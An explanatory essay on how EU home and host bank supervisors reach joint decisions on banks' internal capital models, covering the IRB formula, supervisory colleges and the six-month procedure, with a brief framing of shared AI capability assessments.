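# Joint decisions by home and host supervisors on bank internal models, and what they offer for shared AI capability determinations

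## Why two supervisors have a stake in one bank model

An internal model is a statistical model that a bank builds from its own records and uses to work out how much capital it must have. A bank in the European Union may do this only with its supervisors' permission. Many banks have subsidiaries in several EU countries and want to use one model for the whole group. The parent company's supervisor and the foreign subsidiaries' supervisors must then try to reach a single joint decision, which grants or refuses permission, gives reasons and sets any conditions.

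Under the arrangement, which dates from 2006, several governments jointly decide whether a private company has measured its own risks well enough. Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. A developer may offer the same AI system in dozens of countries, and several governments may want a common finding on whether it has reached a dangerous capability.

### Capital, and how a bank calculates it

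A bank pays for its loans mostly with money it owes to others, such as deposits and bonds. The rest comes from its shareholders and is called capital. Capital is the amount by which the bank's assets exceed its debts, and so the amount the bank can lose before it owes more than it owns. (EU law also counts certain long-term debts as capital if their holders take losses before depositors do.) For example, if a bank has €100 of loans, €92 of deposits and €8 of capital, its shareholders absorb a €5 loss on the loans and the depositors are safe. A €12 loss would leave the bank with only €88 to repay the €92 it owes depositors.

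A capital requirement is the legal minimum for that margin. Regulators attach a risk weight to each loan, because a loan to a stable government and a loan to a property speculator are not equally likely to go wrong. They then add up the weighted amounts and require capital of at least 8% of the total. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 and needs €4 of capital. Further buffers come on top of the 8%.

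The EU's main rulebook here is *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), better known as the Capital Requirements Regulation or CRR. It gives banks two ways to set their risk weights. Under the standardised approach, a bank uses fixed figures that legislators chose to be fairly conservative. Under an internal model approach, the bank estimates most or all of the inputs itself.

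For ordinary lending, the internal method is the Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approach. The bank studies its past loans to see which features of borrowers were associated with default, sorts its current borrowers into grades, and estimates two main numbers for each grade. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within one year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the outstanding debt that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. A formula set by law, which the bank cannot change, then turns these numbers into a capital requirement. When supervisors approve a model, they approve how the bank estimates the formula's inputs.

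Supervisors have good reason to look closely at a bank's model, because the bank profits from making optimistic estimates. Lower estimates of risk reduce its capital requirement, which lets it lend more on the same capital. The latest major reform of the CRR is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In its preamble, the legislators cite an analysis showing that internal models tend to underestimate risk, especially for certain kinds of exposure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which supervisors from the leading economies agree common standards, relied on this analysis after the financial crisis of 2008–2009. The legislators add that models produce lower requirements, on average, than the standardised approach does for the same loans. A lower requirement is not by itself a sign of error, because the standardised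 figures are deliberately conservative and a bank with unusually safe loans should come out below them. Someone has to examine the model to find out whether the lower requirement reflects safer loans or underestimated risk.

Under the 2024 text, a bank needs separate permission for each class of loans, each rating system and each method of estimating LGD, and must have tested each rating system beforehand. It must ask again before making a material change. Once it applies IRB to one type of loan within a class, it must apply IRB to the whole class unless the supervisors agree to an exception, so it cannot normally model only the loans where modelling is to its advantage.

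### Home and host

A bank can operate in a foreign country through a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is legally part of the bank, so its loans are on the bank's balance sheet and the bank's capital backs them. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital and local licence, and the parent owns all or most of its shares. The loans it makes belong to it and are backed by its own capital, so it can fail while the parent survives.

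The home supervisor is the authority that supervises the parent company. A host supervisor is the authority of another country in which the group has a subsidiary or branch. In EU law the authority that supervises the group as a whole has the title of consolidating supervisor, and this is normally the home supervisor. (In the euro area the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks directly, so a large group with companies only in France and Italy may have the same authority at both ends. A group with companies in Austria and Hungary does not.)

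The subsidiary must meet a capital requirement on its own balance sheet, and the group must meet another on a consolidated basis, which treats all its companies as one and cancels out what they owe each other. A mortgage the subsidiary grants enters both calculations, so both supervisors depend on the same estimate of how likely the borrower is to default. The group does not need twice the capital, because the subsidiary's capital generally counts towards the group's total too, within limits where outsiders own some of the subsidiary's shares.

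### One mortgage book, two estimates

Suppose that a bank in country A owns a subsidiary in country B, and that the subsidiary's only business is €10bn of home loans. The bank puts LGD at 20%: after a default, it expects to recover four fifths of the debt, mostly by selling the house. The EU formula for retail loans gives the capital requirement per euro lent, K, as

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

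N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and G is its inverse. R is a correlation, which the European Union has fixed at 0.15 for retail loans secured on residential property. (The legal text states the result as a risk weight, which is K × 12.5. Since 12.5 is one divided by 8%, taking 8% of the weighted amount brings back K.)

The formula assumes that each borrower's fortunes depend partly on the general state of the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck, and R measures how much the economy matters. If R were zero, a large portfolio would have nearly the same default rate every year, but when R is above zero, defaults bunch together in bad years. The expression beginning with N is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, which is where the 0.999 comes from. The formula then subtracts PD, the average default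 rate, because the bank has to cover its average losses separately, through provisions.

The constants are √0.15 × G(0.999) = 0.3873 × 3.0902 = 1.1968, and √0.85 = 0.9220. The rest of the arithmetic for two possible estimates of PD is as follows.

| Step | PD = 0.5% | PD = 1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| G(PD) | −2.5758 | −2.3263 |
| Add 1.1968 | −1.3790 | −1.1295 |
| Divide by 0.9220 | −1.4957 | −1.2251 |
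| Apply N: default rate in the very bad year | 6.74% | 11.03% |
| Subtract PD | 6.24% | 10.03% |
| Multiply by LGD of 20% | 1.247% | 2.005% |
| Multiply by €10bn | €124.7m | €200.5m |

So raising the estimate from half a per cent to one per cent increases the capital requirement by about €76m, or some 61%.

Counting defaults over a few years may not show which estimate is right, because defaults are correlated. If the loans average €200,000, there are 50,000 of them, and the two estimates predict 250 and 500 defaults a year, a difference that would be easy to see if defaults were independent. But under the formula's assumptions, a portfolio with a true average default rate of 1.0% has a default rate below about 0.58% in half of all years, because a few very bad years pull the average up. (Setting the state of the economy to its middle value gives N(−2.3263 / 0.9220), or 0.58%.) A bank with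 records from only five calm years could estimate 0.5% in good faith, and a supervisor who remembers the last housing crash in country B could just as honestly insist on 1.0%.

### What each supervisor stands to lose

Suppose 1.0% is right but the bank has permission to use 0.5%. In the very bad year the subsidiary loses 11.03% × 20% × €10bn, or €220.5m. If it holds only the minimum, it can draw on €124.7m of capital and €10m of provisions (0.5% × 20% × €10bn), which leaves about €86m uncovered. The parent may pay this to protect its reputation, but it may also refuse, because the subsidiary is a separate company. Then the loss falls on the subsidiary's creditors, including depositors whose savings exceed the guaranteed amount, then on country B's deposit guarantee scheme, and perhaps on its taxpayers. The host supervisor is accountable for those losses, so it has strong reason to prefer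 the €200m minimum.

The home supervisor's consolidated figures include the same €10bn of loans. If the estimated PD is too low, the whole group looks stronger than it is, and a rescue would be paid for from capital that also protects depositors in country A. So far, both supervisors want an accurate estimate.

The home and host supervisors have different interests in where the capital is held. If the host supervisor requires the subsidiary to retain money, the parent cannot move it to a struggling company elsewhere. Under the lower estimate, €76m would back about €6bn of further mortgages. If the higher estimate is wrong, the group gives up that lending needlessly, and would-be borrowers in country B lose out too. A host supervisor who asks for slightly too much capital makes local depositors safer, while shareholders abroad bear much of the cost. If the home supervisor accepts slightly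 too little, much of the risk falls on people in another country. The two supervisors can therefore favour different capital requirements even when both act in good faith.

The difference in size between the group and its subsidiary makes the problem worse. If the group has €20bn of capital, €76m is under 0.4% of it, and the home supervisor may reasonably spend its time on other things. For the subsidiary, the same sum is 61% of the lower requirement. A subsidiary that is a tiny part of the group's accounts may also be one of the largest lenders in country B.

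The two authorities could arithmetically use different figures, 0.5% in the group's calculation and 1.0% in the subsidiary's, but the bank would then have to maintain two versions of its model, and the same household would have two official default probabilities. With subsidiaries in ten countries, there could be eleven versions. That would defeat the purpose of a group model, which is to compare risks across the group on one scale.

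The 2024 reform narrowed the range of such disputes with an output floor. A bank that uses internal models must now also calculate its total risk-weighted amount under the standardised approaches, and once a phase-in period ends, the total it uses may not be below 72.5% of that figure. If the standardised approach gave the mortgages in the example an average risk weight of 30% (an illustrative assumption), the standardised total would be €3bn, the floor €2.175bn, and the lowest possible requirement 8% of that, or €174m. The choice between the two estimates would then change the requirement by €26m instead of €76m. Member states may exempt a subsidiary from the floor only when its parent is in the same member state, so a foreign-owned subsidiary must still meet the floor on its own. The European Union's stated reason is that capital should be available where savings need protecting, which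 is a host supervisor's argument.

### From the Concordat to the Capital Requirements Regulation

Supervisors first tried to divide these responsibilities after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. According to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*, confusion over settling Herstatt's liabilities led the Basel Committee to make an agreement on supervisory roles its first task. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries accepted the agreement, later known as the Basel Concordat, in 1975. It had no legal force. The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) describes the Concordat and its 1983 revision as recommended guidance that members undertook to work towards.

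The revised version, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), was written mainly to incorporate the newer idea of consolidated supervision, that no authority can be sure a bank is sound without examining its business worldwide. The Committee started from the principles that no foreign establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. It then divided the work by legal form. A branch cannot be solvent or insolvent apart from its parent, so its solvency is primarily a matter for the home supervisor. For a subsidiary, the Committee made solvency "a joint responsibility of both host and parent authorities". The host supervisor assesses the subsidiary as a separate company under local law, and the home supervisor assesses whether it could endanger the parent.

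The Concordat contains no method for reaching a joint answer. If one authority distrusts the other, it acts alone. A host that considers the supervision of the parent inadequate can bar the subsidiary from operating or attach conditions to its business. A home supervisor that considers the host's supervision inadequate should extend its own as far as it can, or else discourage the bank from keeping the establishment. This was workable while supervisors had few model-based judgements to share. Under the first Basel capital accord, of 1988, the risk weights for loans came from a short common table, so two supervisors would usually give the same mortgage the same weight.

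Basel II, the second accord, let banks estimate credit risk themselves. While it was still in draft, the Basel Committee's *High-level principles for the cross-border implementation of the New Accord* (2003) noted that the rules would apply at each level of a banking group, so home and host supervisors would both have to assess the same bank's calculations. A group that had built one model at head office would have to apply separately in every country where it owned a bank, and the supervisor in any of them could refuse or demand changes. The Committee urged closer cooperation. Its first principle left national supervisors' legal responsibilities unchanged, and its second made the home supervisor responsible for overseeing how the group as a whole applied the accord. Neither principle settles what happens when the home supervisor is satisfied with a model and a host supervisor is not.

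EU legislators settled this in Article 129(2) of *Directive 2006/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). A banking group would send one application to the consolidating supervisor, and the authorities concerned would work together to reach a joint decision by a deadline. If they missed it, the consolidating supervisor would decide alone. Either way, every authority concerned had to accept the outcome and apply it, which transferred power to the consolidating supervisor. The supervisor in country B could hold out for its €200m under the Concordat, but the directive could oblige it to accept €125m for a company that it had licensed and whose failure it would have to deal with.

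Article 20 of the CRR took over the scheme in 2013 in much the same words and also let dissatisfied supervisors refer a dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical standards for bank supervision. Under the same article, supervisors must let a parent and its subsidiaries that use the IRB approach on a unified basis meet the qualifying criteria together, in a way that fits how the group is organised. A subsidiary therefore need not prove that it could have run the model by itself.

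### The models that supervisors can still approve

In its consultation on the joint-decision procedure, EBA (2014) listed models for credit risk, counterparty credit risk, market risk and operational risk. The first three remain. Credit risk models are the IRB models from the mortgage example. Counterparty credit risk models cover the risk that the other party to a derivative or similar contract defaults before paying what it owes. Market risk models estimate what the bank could lose on its trading positions when prices move.

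The 2024 reform abolished models for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events, such as a fraud or a lawsuit. The European Union's reasons are that banks' modelling practices had varied so widely that nobody could compare the results, and that the old standardised methods had not been sensitive enough to risk. One standard method now applies to every bank. The reform also removed the provision that had shown the conflict between home and host supervisors most plainly. It required a group applying to use an operational risk model to describe how it would allocate the capital among its companies, and to say whether it intended to count diversification effects. If a group claims that it needs less capital than its companies would need separately, because they will not all suffer their worst losses in the same year, someone must decide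 which companies' requirements to reduce.

EBA (2025) removed operational risk models from its draft of the procedural rules in March 2025, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2338* (2025) made the change law that November. The regulation covers two sets of market risk models because the EU has postponed its new market risk rules and banks must keep applying the old ones until 1 January 2027.

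Banks may also model less of their credit risk than before. They may no longer use IRB for shareholdings. For loans to other banks and to companies with annual sales above €500m, they may still estimate PD but must use the LGD set in law, because these borrowers default too rarely for a bank to learn much about its losses from its own records. Banks may still model home loans, and a bank with IRB permission for them must estimate both PD and LGD itself.

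## What a supervisory college is, and what it is not

In the EU, a supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities that supervise one cross-border bank. It gives them a regular way to exchange documents and argue about them before they agree on the group's model. Each banking group has its own college, so a supervisor whose country has many foreign-owned banks belongs to many colleges.

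The legal basis for supervisory colleges is Article 116 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Directive or CRD. The CRR applies directly to banks, while the CRD mainly sets out what governments and supervisors must do. Two European Commission regulations add detail to Article 116. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) determines who belongs to a college and what members must tell each other, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) contains the procedures and standard forms.

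### Who belongs

The consolidating supervisor sets up the college and chairs it. The supervisor first maps the group by listing its banks, branches and other financial companies, how important each one is, and which authority is responsible for it. The authorities that could become members comment on the draft. The consolidating supervisor then asks authorities to join, and any authority that does not object by the deadline becomes a member.

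| Authority | Place in the college |
|---|---|
| Supervisors of subsidiaries in other EU countries | Member; the chair must ask them |
| Supervisors of EU countries with a significant branch | Member; the chair must ask them |
| National central banks that help to supervise those companies | Member; the chair must ask them |
| EBA | Member; the chair must ask it |
| Non-EU supervisors of a subsidiary or branch with more than 1% of the group's assets | Observer; the chair must ask them if their secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's |
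| The group's resolution authority, which plans for the bank's failure, and its lead anti-money-laundering supervisor | Observer; the chair must ask them |
| Supervisors of EU countries with smaller branches, other non-EU supervisors, consumer protection and market authorities | Observer; the chair may ask them |

(The 1% test also counts off-balance-sheet items, such as guarantees that the bank has given.)

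An observer has a much weaker position than a member. The chair may invite it only for the agenda items that matter to its work, and sends it only the information relevant to that work. Any member can object, in writing and with full reasons, to an optional observer or to the terms on which any observer takes part. The chair must then try to reach an agreement, and it can invite optional observers only when every member has agreed, so a single host supervisor can keep one out.

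The EBA is a member of every college, although it supervises no bank itself. Under Article 116, it monitors how colleges work and tries to make them work consistently. An authority that is unhappy with how a college is run can ask the EBA for help, and the EBA may also step in on its own initiative.

### The written agreement

The members work under a written agreement. The consolidating supervisor drafts it from a standard template, asks the other members for their views and, where necessary, must explain why it has not adopted a suggestion. Members consent in writing, and an email is enough.

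The agreement covers what information the members will exchange, how often, and over which secure channels. It also covers how they will treat confidential material, who communicates with the bank, what everyone does in an emergency, and any arrangements for one authority to take on a task for another. Members can test the agreement with a simulation exercise if they and the chair think one is necessary.

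The chair has much of the practical control. It sets the objectives and agenda of each meeting, chooses which authorities attend, and passes on the information that members send in. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, before withholding information it considers irrelevant to a member, the chair must consult that member and give it the key points so that the member can judge for itself. Under the CRD, the chair must also tell all members, including those it did not invite, what a meeting will discuss and afterwards what came of it.

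### A year's work

A college must meet at least once a year unless all its members agree to a different frequency. Its yearly cycle runs roughly as follows.

Each supervisor first calculates an agreed set of indicators for the banks it supervises, using figures that banks already report. The indicators must cover capital and leverage, liquidity, asset quality, funding, profitability and concentration of risk. For example, the supervisor in country B sends in the values for the mortgage subsidiary and gets back the values for the other subsidiaries, the parent and the group.

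The supervisors also exchange the results of their own annual reviews, which cover each bank's business model, management, individual risks, stress test results and inspection findings. The college uses this material to prepare a group risk assessment and a group liquidity risk assessment.

The consolidating supervisor and the subsidiaries' supervisors use those reports to reach joint decisions on capital and liquidity. The capital decision sets how much capital each bank and the group must hold above the legal minimum. This differs from a model permission, which changes how the bank calculates that minimum.

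After those decisions, members send the chair their contributions to an examination programme. The programme contains each authority's own inspection plans, the areas in which they will work together, who will do what, and when. As part of this work, members must also discuss whether one authority could do a task for another, so that the bank does not answer the same request twice. They need not agree to do this, but if they cannot agree, the chair must inform the EBA.

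The bank must also have a group recovery plan for restoring its finances after a severe loss. The chair sends it to the members, and the supervisors concerned try to reach a joint decision on whether it is good enough. At least once a year, members review their own plan for handling an emergency at the bank.

Approved models come up throughout the year. Suppose the supervisor in country B concludes that the subsidiary's mortgage model has a serious flaw. It must immediately share its assessment of the flaw, its view of the bank's plan to repair it, and any intention to restrict or withdraw permission. The authorities concerned then work together on a remedy. To restrict or withdraw the permission, they follow the same joint procedure as for granting one. If they prefer to leave the model in use and demand extra capital, they do that through the capital decision. (The delegated regulation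 still covers the abolished operational risk models here.)

### What changed in 2025

The two regulations replaced a pair from 2016, and most of their procedural articles have a counterpart in the older pair. For example, the EBA was already a member of every college under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/98* (2016). The new regulations have been in force since 28 August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Regulatory Monitoring* (2025).

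Some of the changes follow amendments to the CRD, which no longer covers investment firms. A group whose foreign subsidiaries are all outside the EU now needs a college. A non-EU banking group may in some cases hold its EU banks through two separate EU parent companies. It then has two colleges, and the leader of each is an observer in the other.

Other changes address weaknesses the EBA found in its monitoring, including patchy exchange of early warning indicators and weak links with resolution and anti-money-laundering authorities. A&O Shearman point out that the delegated regulation has new articles on sharing information with these authorities, which take part as observers. The implementing regulation adds a procedure for what the Commission calls an event of adverse material effect, a setback that could seriously damage a bank in the group. The members must describe in their written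 agreement what would count as such an event and what they would tell each other. When one happens, they can use a standard form without first deciding whether it is an emergency.

The Commission also let the chair choose between physical and online meetings, a practice that colleges had adopted during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Why the college itself decides nothing

The authorities in a supervisory college approve models and set capital requirements, each using the powers it has under its own law. EU law gives the college itself no legal personality and no power to order a bank to do anything. Article 116 describes the college as a framework within which authorities carry out their tasks, and provides that its existence does not affect their rights and responsibilities. A bank that wanted to contest a requirement would have to challenge the authority that imposed it.

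This explains a qualification in the rule about who should attend. The people an authority sends must be able to commit it to the decisions planned for the meeting, but only "to the maximum extent possible". A representative in the college cannot take decisions that the authority's board keeps for itself.

Not every member takes part in every decision. When a model turns out to be flawed, the consolidating supervisor decides whether to withdraw permission, together with the members whose banks use the model and are affected by the flaw. If a group has subsidiaries in ten countries and uses a model in only three of them, at most four authorities decide, and the other members hear about it if it is relevant to their work.

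### Information agreements and the Basel principles

Supervisors can cooperate through much simpler arrangements than this. The simplest is a memorandum of understanding between two authorities, which records what confidential information they will share and how they will protect it. The memorandum states what the authorities intend to do, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) notes that such statements are not necessarily legally binding.

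Bilateral agreements become unwieldy as a bank expands into more countries. A home supervisor and ten host supervisors form 55 pairs, and if any pair lacks an agreement, those two may be unable to speak freely in a meeting they both attend. The Basel Committee suggests filling such gaps with a confidentiality agreement for the whole college. Even a full set of 55 agreements would only let the supervisors share information, without requiring them to produce a common assessment of the bank or setting a deadline for one.

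The Basel principles do describe colleges, and they apply to international banks anywhere in the world. The Committee defines a college very loosely, as a set of continuing relationships among supervisors that includes their letters and emails. It leaves membership to the home supervisor's discretion and observes that the more members a college has, the less they may tell each other. One answer is to have a small core college for detailed discussion and a larger "universal" college for everyone else. (EU colleges may have similar inner groups, provided that the chair keeps all members informed.)

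The Committee is more cautious about joint decisions than EU legislators are. It says colleges "generally are not intended to be decision-making bodies". Supervisors may use a college to reach a view on a bank's internal model, and the Committee suggests how they might divide the work, but they have no duty to agree and no procedure to follow if they don't. An EU college is not a decision-making body either, but EU law separately obliges some of its members to try to reach joint decisions, which they prepare in the college. If country B were outside the EU, its supervisor could attend the same meetings and read many of the same papers, but it would not have that obligation.

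### When one authority is both home and host

A more radical solution is to have only one supervisor. On 4 November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area. These are broadly those with more than €30bn of assets and others of particular importance to their country or the EU. National authorities still supervise the smaller banks, under the ECB's oversight. EU countries outside the euro can choose to join the system.

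Before the ECB took over their supervision, a large French bank and its Italian subsidiary needed a joint decision from the French and Italian supervisors to use the same model. The EU's rules on cooperation between a group's supervisors do not apply where the ECB is the only supervisor involved, so the ECB now decides alone whether to grant permission.

Italy and France may still disagree, since each has its own depositors and the ECB's team for each bank includes staff from the national authorities. But the disagreement now takes place inside the ECB, where a vote can settle it. Every participating country has a representative on the ECB's Supervisory Board, which normally decides by simple majority, so a decision can go ahead even if a national supervisor votes against it. Formally, the Board proposes a decision, which stands unless the ECB's Governing Council objects.

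Supervisory colleges are still needed now that the ECB supervises banks. Suppose a large Austrian bank has subsidiaries in Slovakia, Hungary and Serbia. Slovakia uses the euro, so the ECB supervises both the parent and the Slovak subsidiary and has no other supervisor to consult about them. Hungary is in the EU but outside the ECB's supervisory system, so its supervisor is a member of the college and the ECB must seek joint decisions with it. Serbia is outside the EU, so its supervisor can only observe. If the parent were in Sweden, which is also outside the ECB's system, the Swedish authority would chair the college and the ECB would be a host supervisor. A small group with banks in two euro-area countries may still have different national supervisors for the parent and the subsidiary, in which case those supervisors need their own college.

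If the Austrian bank sold its Hungarian subsidiary, the ECB would be the only EU authority left to take part in a joint decision. The CRD does not explicitly address this case, but in EBA's *Article 116 Colleges of Supervisors*, a published answer to a supervisor's question, European Commission staff concluded that the ECB must still set up a college. They reasoned that supervisors need one to exchange information and plan for emergencies even when they have no joint decision to make. The answer is an unofficial opinion, and only the Court of Justice can settle what EU law means.

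### Small hosts, branches and outsiders

The membership rules look tidy in a table. They are harder on some supervisors than others.

A group with €400bn of assets might own a €3bn bank that holds 40% of all deposits in a small country. The bank is only 0.75% of the group but is very important to the country. If the country is in the EU, its supervisor must be invited to join the college, because the rule for subsidiaries has no minimum size. The map of the group must also show the bank's local importance, including whether it has more than 2% of the country's deposits and how its closure would affect the payment system. The supervisor takes part in joint decisions on the subsidiary's capital, but it is not guaranteed a seat at every meeting. The chair chooses who attends, and must take into account the subsidiary's importance to the group and to the country.

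If the same subsidiary were outside the EU, its supervisor would be in a much weaker position. The duty to invite a non-EU supervisor normally begins when the subsidiary exceeds 1% of the group's assets, and a 40% share of local deposits does not trigger it. Below that threshold, an invitation is optional and any member can oppose it. Basel Committee guidance, which a small country cannot enforce, asks home supervisors to consider the bank's importance in the host country when they choose members. If they leave a host out, they should explain why on request and consider other ways to keep it informed.

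If a host country has only a branch of the bank, its supervisor becomes a member of the college if the branch is significant. Significance depends on factors such as whether the branch holds more than 2% of the country's deposits, and the host supervisor can ask for the branch to have that status. Membership gives the host supervisor no vote on capital, because a branch has no capital of its own. Where a bank has significant foreign branches in the EU but no college under Article 116, the home supervisor must set up a separate kind of college, in which it tells the other supervisors what capital requirement it has set. If a bank turned a foreign subsidiary into a branch, the host supervisor would therefore still receive information and be able to comment, but its agreement would no longer be required.

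Until recently, EU branches of non-EU banks had no colleges of their own. The EBA published final draft rules for such colleges in January 2026 and has sent them to the Commission (EBA, 2026). Simmons & Simmons' *EBA final RTS* explains that branches in the top regulatory class, broadly the larger ones and those with substantial retail deposits, must have a college even if the group's EU subsidiaries do not yet have one.

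Non-EU supervisors must also meet a confidentiality test. Members of a college share inspection findings and doubts about a bank's solvency, and a leak could start a run on the bank. Under Article 116, a non-EU supervisor can therefore join only if its confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's "in the opinion of all competent authorities". The chair circulates its opinion on equivalence, and members have until a deadline to object. Because all members must agree, one doubtful member can delay the admission of even a supervisor whom the chair would otherwise have to invite. The Basel Committee recommends that supervisors look beyond the legal text and consider whether an authority can protect information in practice, including its political and judicial credibility.

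A non-EU supervisor that passes is still not bound by EU law. It takes part under the college's written agreement, which it has accepted voluntarily. It may contribute to the assessment of a model but has no vote on the joint decision. The United Kingdom's supervisor has been in this position since the country left the EU's single market at the end of 2020. Before that, it was a full member of colleges and the consolidating supervisor for the large British banks.

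## How a joint decision on a model is reached

A banking group applies to its consolidating supervisor to use a shared model. Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (CRR) requires that supervisor and the host supervisors concerned to do "everything within their power" to reach a joint decision within six months.

Article 20 sets the deadline but few of the steps. Supervisors follow the steps in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/100* (2016), which the Commission amended in November 2025 without changing any step or deadline. According to the EBA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards on amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/100* (2025), the EBA had considered whether a decade of practice called for further changes, and supervisors thought the procedure robust enough to keep.

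Suppose the group from the mortgage example, with its parent in country A and its €10bn subsidiary in country B, also has mortgage subsidiaries in country C, which is in the EU, and country D, which is not. The group wants to use the same model in all of them. The supervisors in A, B and C have to agree, but D's supervisor has no vote.

### Checking that the application is complete

The consolidating supervisor in A must forward the application to the supervisors in B and C within 10 days. All three then check whether it is complete. They have six weeks from the day the application reached A, so if forwarding takes all 10 days, the supervisors in B and C have 32 days left.

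Host supervisors had reason to want a fixed limit on how long the consolidating supervisor can take to forward an application. EBA (2014), the final draft of the original rules, reported that some had received applications late, or after the consolidating supervisor had already told the bank whether its application was complete. It was also unclear whether home and host supervisors agreed on the day the six months had begun. When the EBA consulted on the 2025 amendment, one respondent asked for a more flexible limit in complex multinational cases. The EBA kept the 10 days because the consolidating supervisor only has to forward the documents, without first judging their quality.

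An application is complete if it contains all the information supervisors need to test the model against the CRR, whether or not the model meets those rules. For example, an application is incomplete if the bank leaves out the records behind its estimate of default rates in country B. Once the records are included, the application is complete even if B's supervisor thinks they point to 1.0% rather than 0.5%, and the supervisors argue about the estimate later.

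A host supervisor that does not reply within the six weeks counts as having found the application complete. But if even one supervisor finds it incomplete, the consolidating supervisor must tell the bank what is missing and let the bank supply it. When the new material arrives, the supervisors have another 10 days to forward it and another six weeks to recheck the application. The European Commission set no limit on the number of rounds.

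### When the six months begin

Suppose the bank applies on 1 March, the supervisors find a gap in the application, and the bank fills it on 1 May.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The consolidating supervisor receives the application |
| 11 March | Last day to forward it to B and C |
| 12 April | Last day of the first completeness check |
| 1 May | The bank supplies the missing information; the six months begin |
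| 11 May | Last day to forward the new information |
| 12 June | Last day of the second completeness check, and last day to settle the timetable |
| 1 November | Joint decision due |

The supervisors may take until 12 June to conclude that the application is now complete, but the six months count from 1 May, the day the missing information arrived. If they take until 12 June, 42 of the 184 days have already gone, and they have 142 days, or about 20 weeks, to examine the model, write their reports, negotiate and sign.

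The EBA deliberately specified that the six months run from the day the consolidating supervisor receives the complete application, not from the day the supervisors finish checking it. If a bank submitted an application with no gaps on 1 March, the joint decision would be due on 1 September, even if the supervisors took until 12 April to confirm that nothing was missing. To avoid disputes, the consolidating supervisor must tell the bank and the other supervisors when the six months began.

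Supervisors cannot extend or suspend the six-month period. They may ask the bank for more information at any time, but the days they spend waiting for it count toward the six months. If B's supervisor asks in August to see the model run on data from the last housing crash, and the bank needs five weeks to produce the results, those five weeks come out of the 142 days.

This gives supervisors a reason to be strict at the start, since the days before the application is complete don't count toward their deadline. The European Commission tried to limit this by stating in its preamble that the completeness check should not become an assessment of the model. The two are not always easy to distinguish. A supervisor who asks for more years of default data could be pointing out a gap in the application or disputing the model's estimate.

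### Who examines what

The supervisors must agree on a timetable and a division of work within six weeks of receiving the complete application. The timetable has dates for at least ten steps, beginning with the agreement on the division of work and ending with the announcement to the bank. It must be proportionate to the application and take account of the other work the supervisors have planned for the year in the college's examination programme. The bank gets a provisional date for any discussion with the supervisors and an estimate of when it will hear the outcome.

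If the supervisors cannot agree on the timetable, the consolidating supervisor sets it after considering the others' views and reservations, which prevents a host from using up the six months arguing about dates. The regulation has no equally clear rule for settling disagreements over the division of work. The supervisors are supposed to agree on it, and the consolidating supervisor must consult the others before changing it. But the preamble makes the consolidating supervisor ultimately responsible for determining the steps, which probably gives it a stronger position in a dispute about tasks as well.

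When dividing the work, the supervisors must consider how complex the application is, how much it matters to each bank in the group, and what kinds of risk it covers and where. They must also consider whether each authority can do its part and give a fully reasoned opinion. These factors can conflict. The home loans are the whole business of the subsidiary in B, which is a reason to give B's supervisor a large part of the work. But if that supervisor employs only two model specialists, that is a reason to give it less.

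A separate rule requires each country's supervisor to have its own responsibilities when a risk lies in one country and the bank manages it in another. Suppose staff at head office in A built the mortgage model and decide which applicants in B get a loan. B's supervisor might examine whether the default data represent local borrowers, and how long it takes to repossess and sell a house through the local courts, which affects LGD. A's supervisor might examine the statistical method, the computer systems and the staff who run them.

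This rule makes practical sense because home and host supervisors tend to know different things about a group model. It also stops the home supervisor from claiming the whole examination on the grounds that the model's developers work at head office.

### Reports, conditions and the draft

Each supervisor then writes an assessment report on its part. The report must contain a reasoned opinion on whether to grant the permission and findings on the matters that the CRR requires supervisors to assess. It may also contain conditions and recommendations. The bank must meet any conditions before it uses the permission, and the supervisor must give a reason and a timetable for each. Recommendations cover weaknesses in the model that the bank should fix, and the decision may include a date for fixing them. The EBA clarified the distinction between conditions and recommendations after its 2014 consultation.

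A permission is either granted or refused, but supervisors can compromise by attaching conditions to it. In the example, B's supervisor thinks the bank's PD estimate of 0.5% is half what it should be. The supervisors could agree to grant permission on condition that the bank first adds the years of the last housing crash to its data for B and estimates PD again. If the new estimate were 0.8%, the formula used earlier would give the subsidiary a capital requirement of about €173m. That is between the €125m based on the bank's original estimate and the roughly €200m that B's supervisor wanted, and it rests on evidence both supervisors can examine.

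The reports go to the consolidating supervisor, which forwards a report to another supervisor if it is relevant to that supervisor's own assessment, so B's supervisor has no automatic right to see everything C's supervisor has written. This saves the hosts from reading about loans that don't concern them, but it also means that only the consolidating supervisor is certain to have seen every report.

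The consolidating supervisor discusses the reports with the hosts and writes a draft decision with full reasons. The draft names the authorities and banks it covers, and sets out whether to grant the permission, from what date and on what conditions. It must also briefly describe the assessment results for each bank in the group. These results are useful to a host because a model can predict defaults well across the group but badly in one country. The supervisors discuss the draft and, where national law requires it, consult the bank.

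### Agreement in writing

After any revisions, the consolidating supervisor sends out a final draft with a deadline for replies. A supervisor that does not disagree must send its written agreement by then, and an email is enough. The joint decision is reached only when all the supervisors concerned have agreed in writing.

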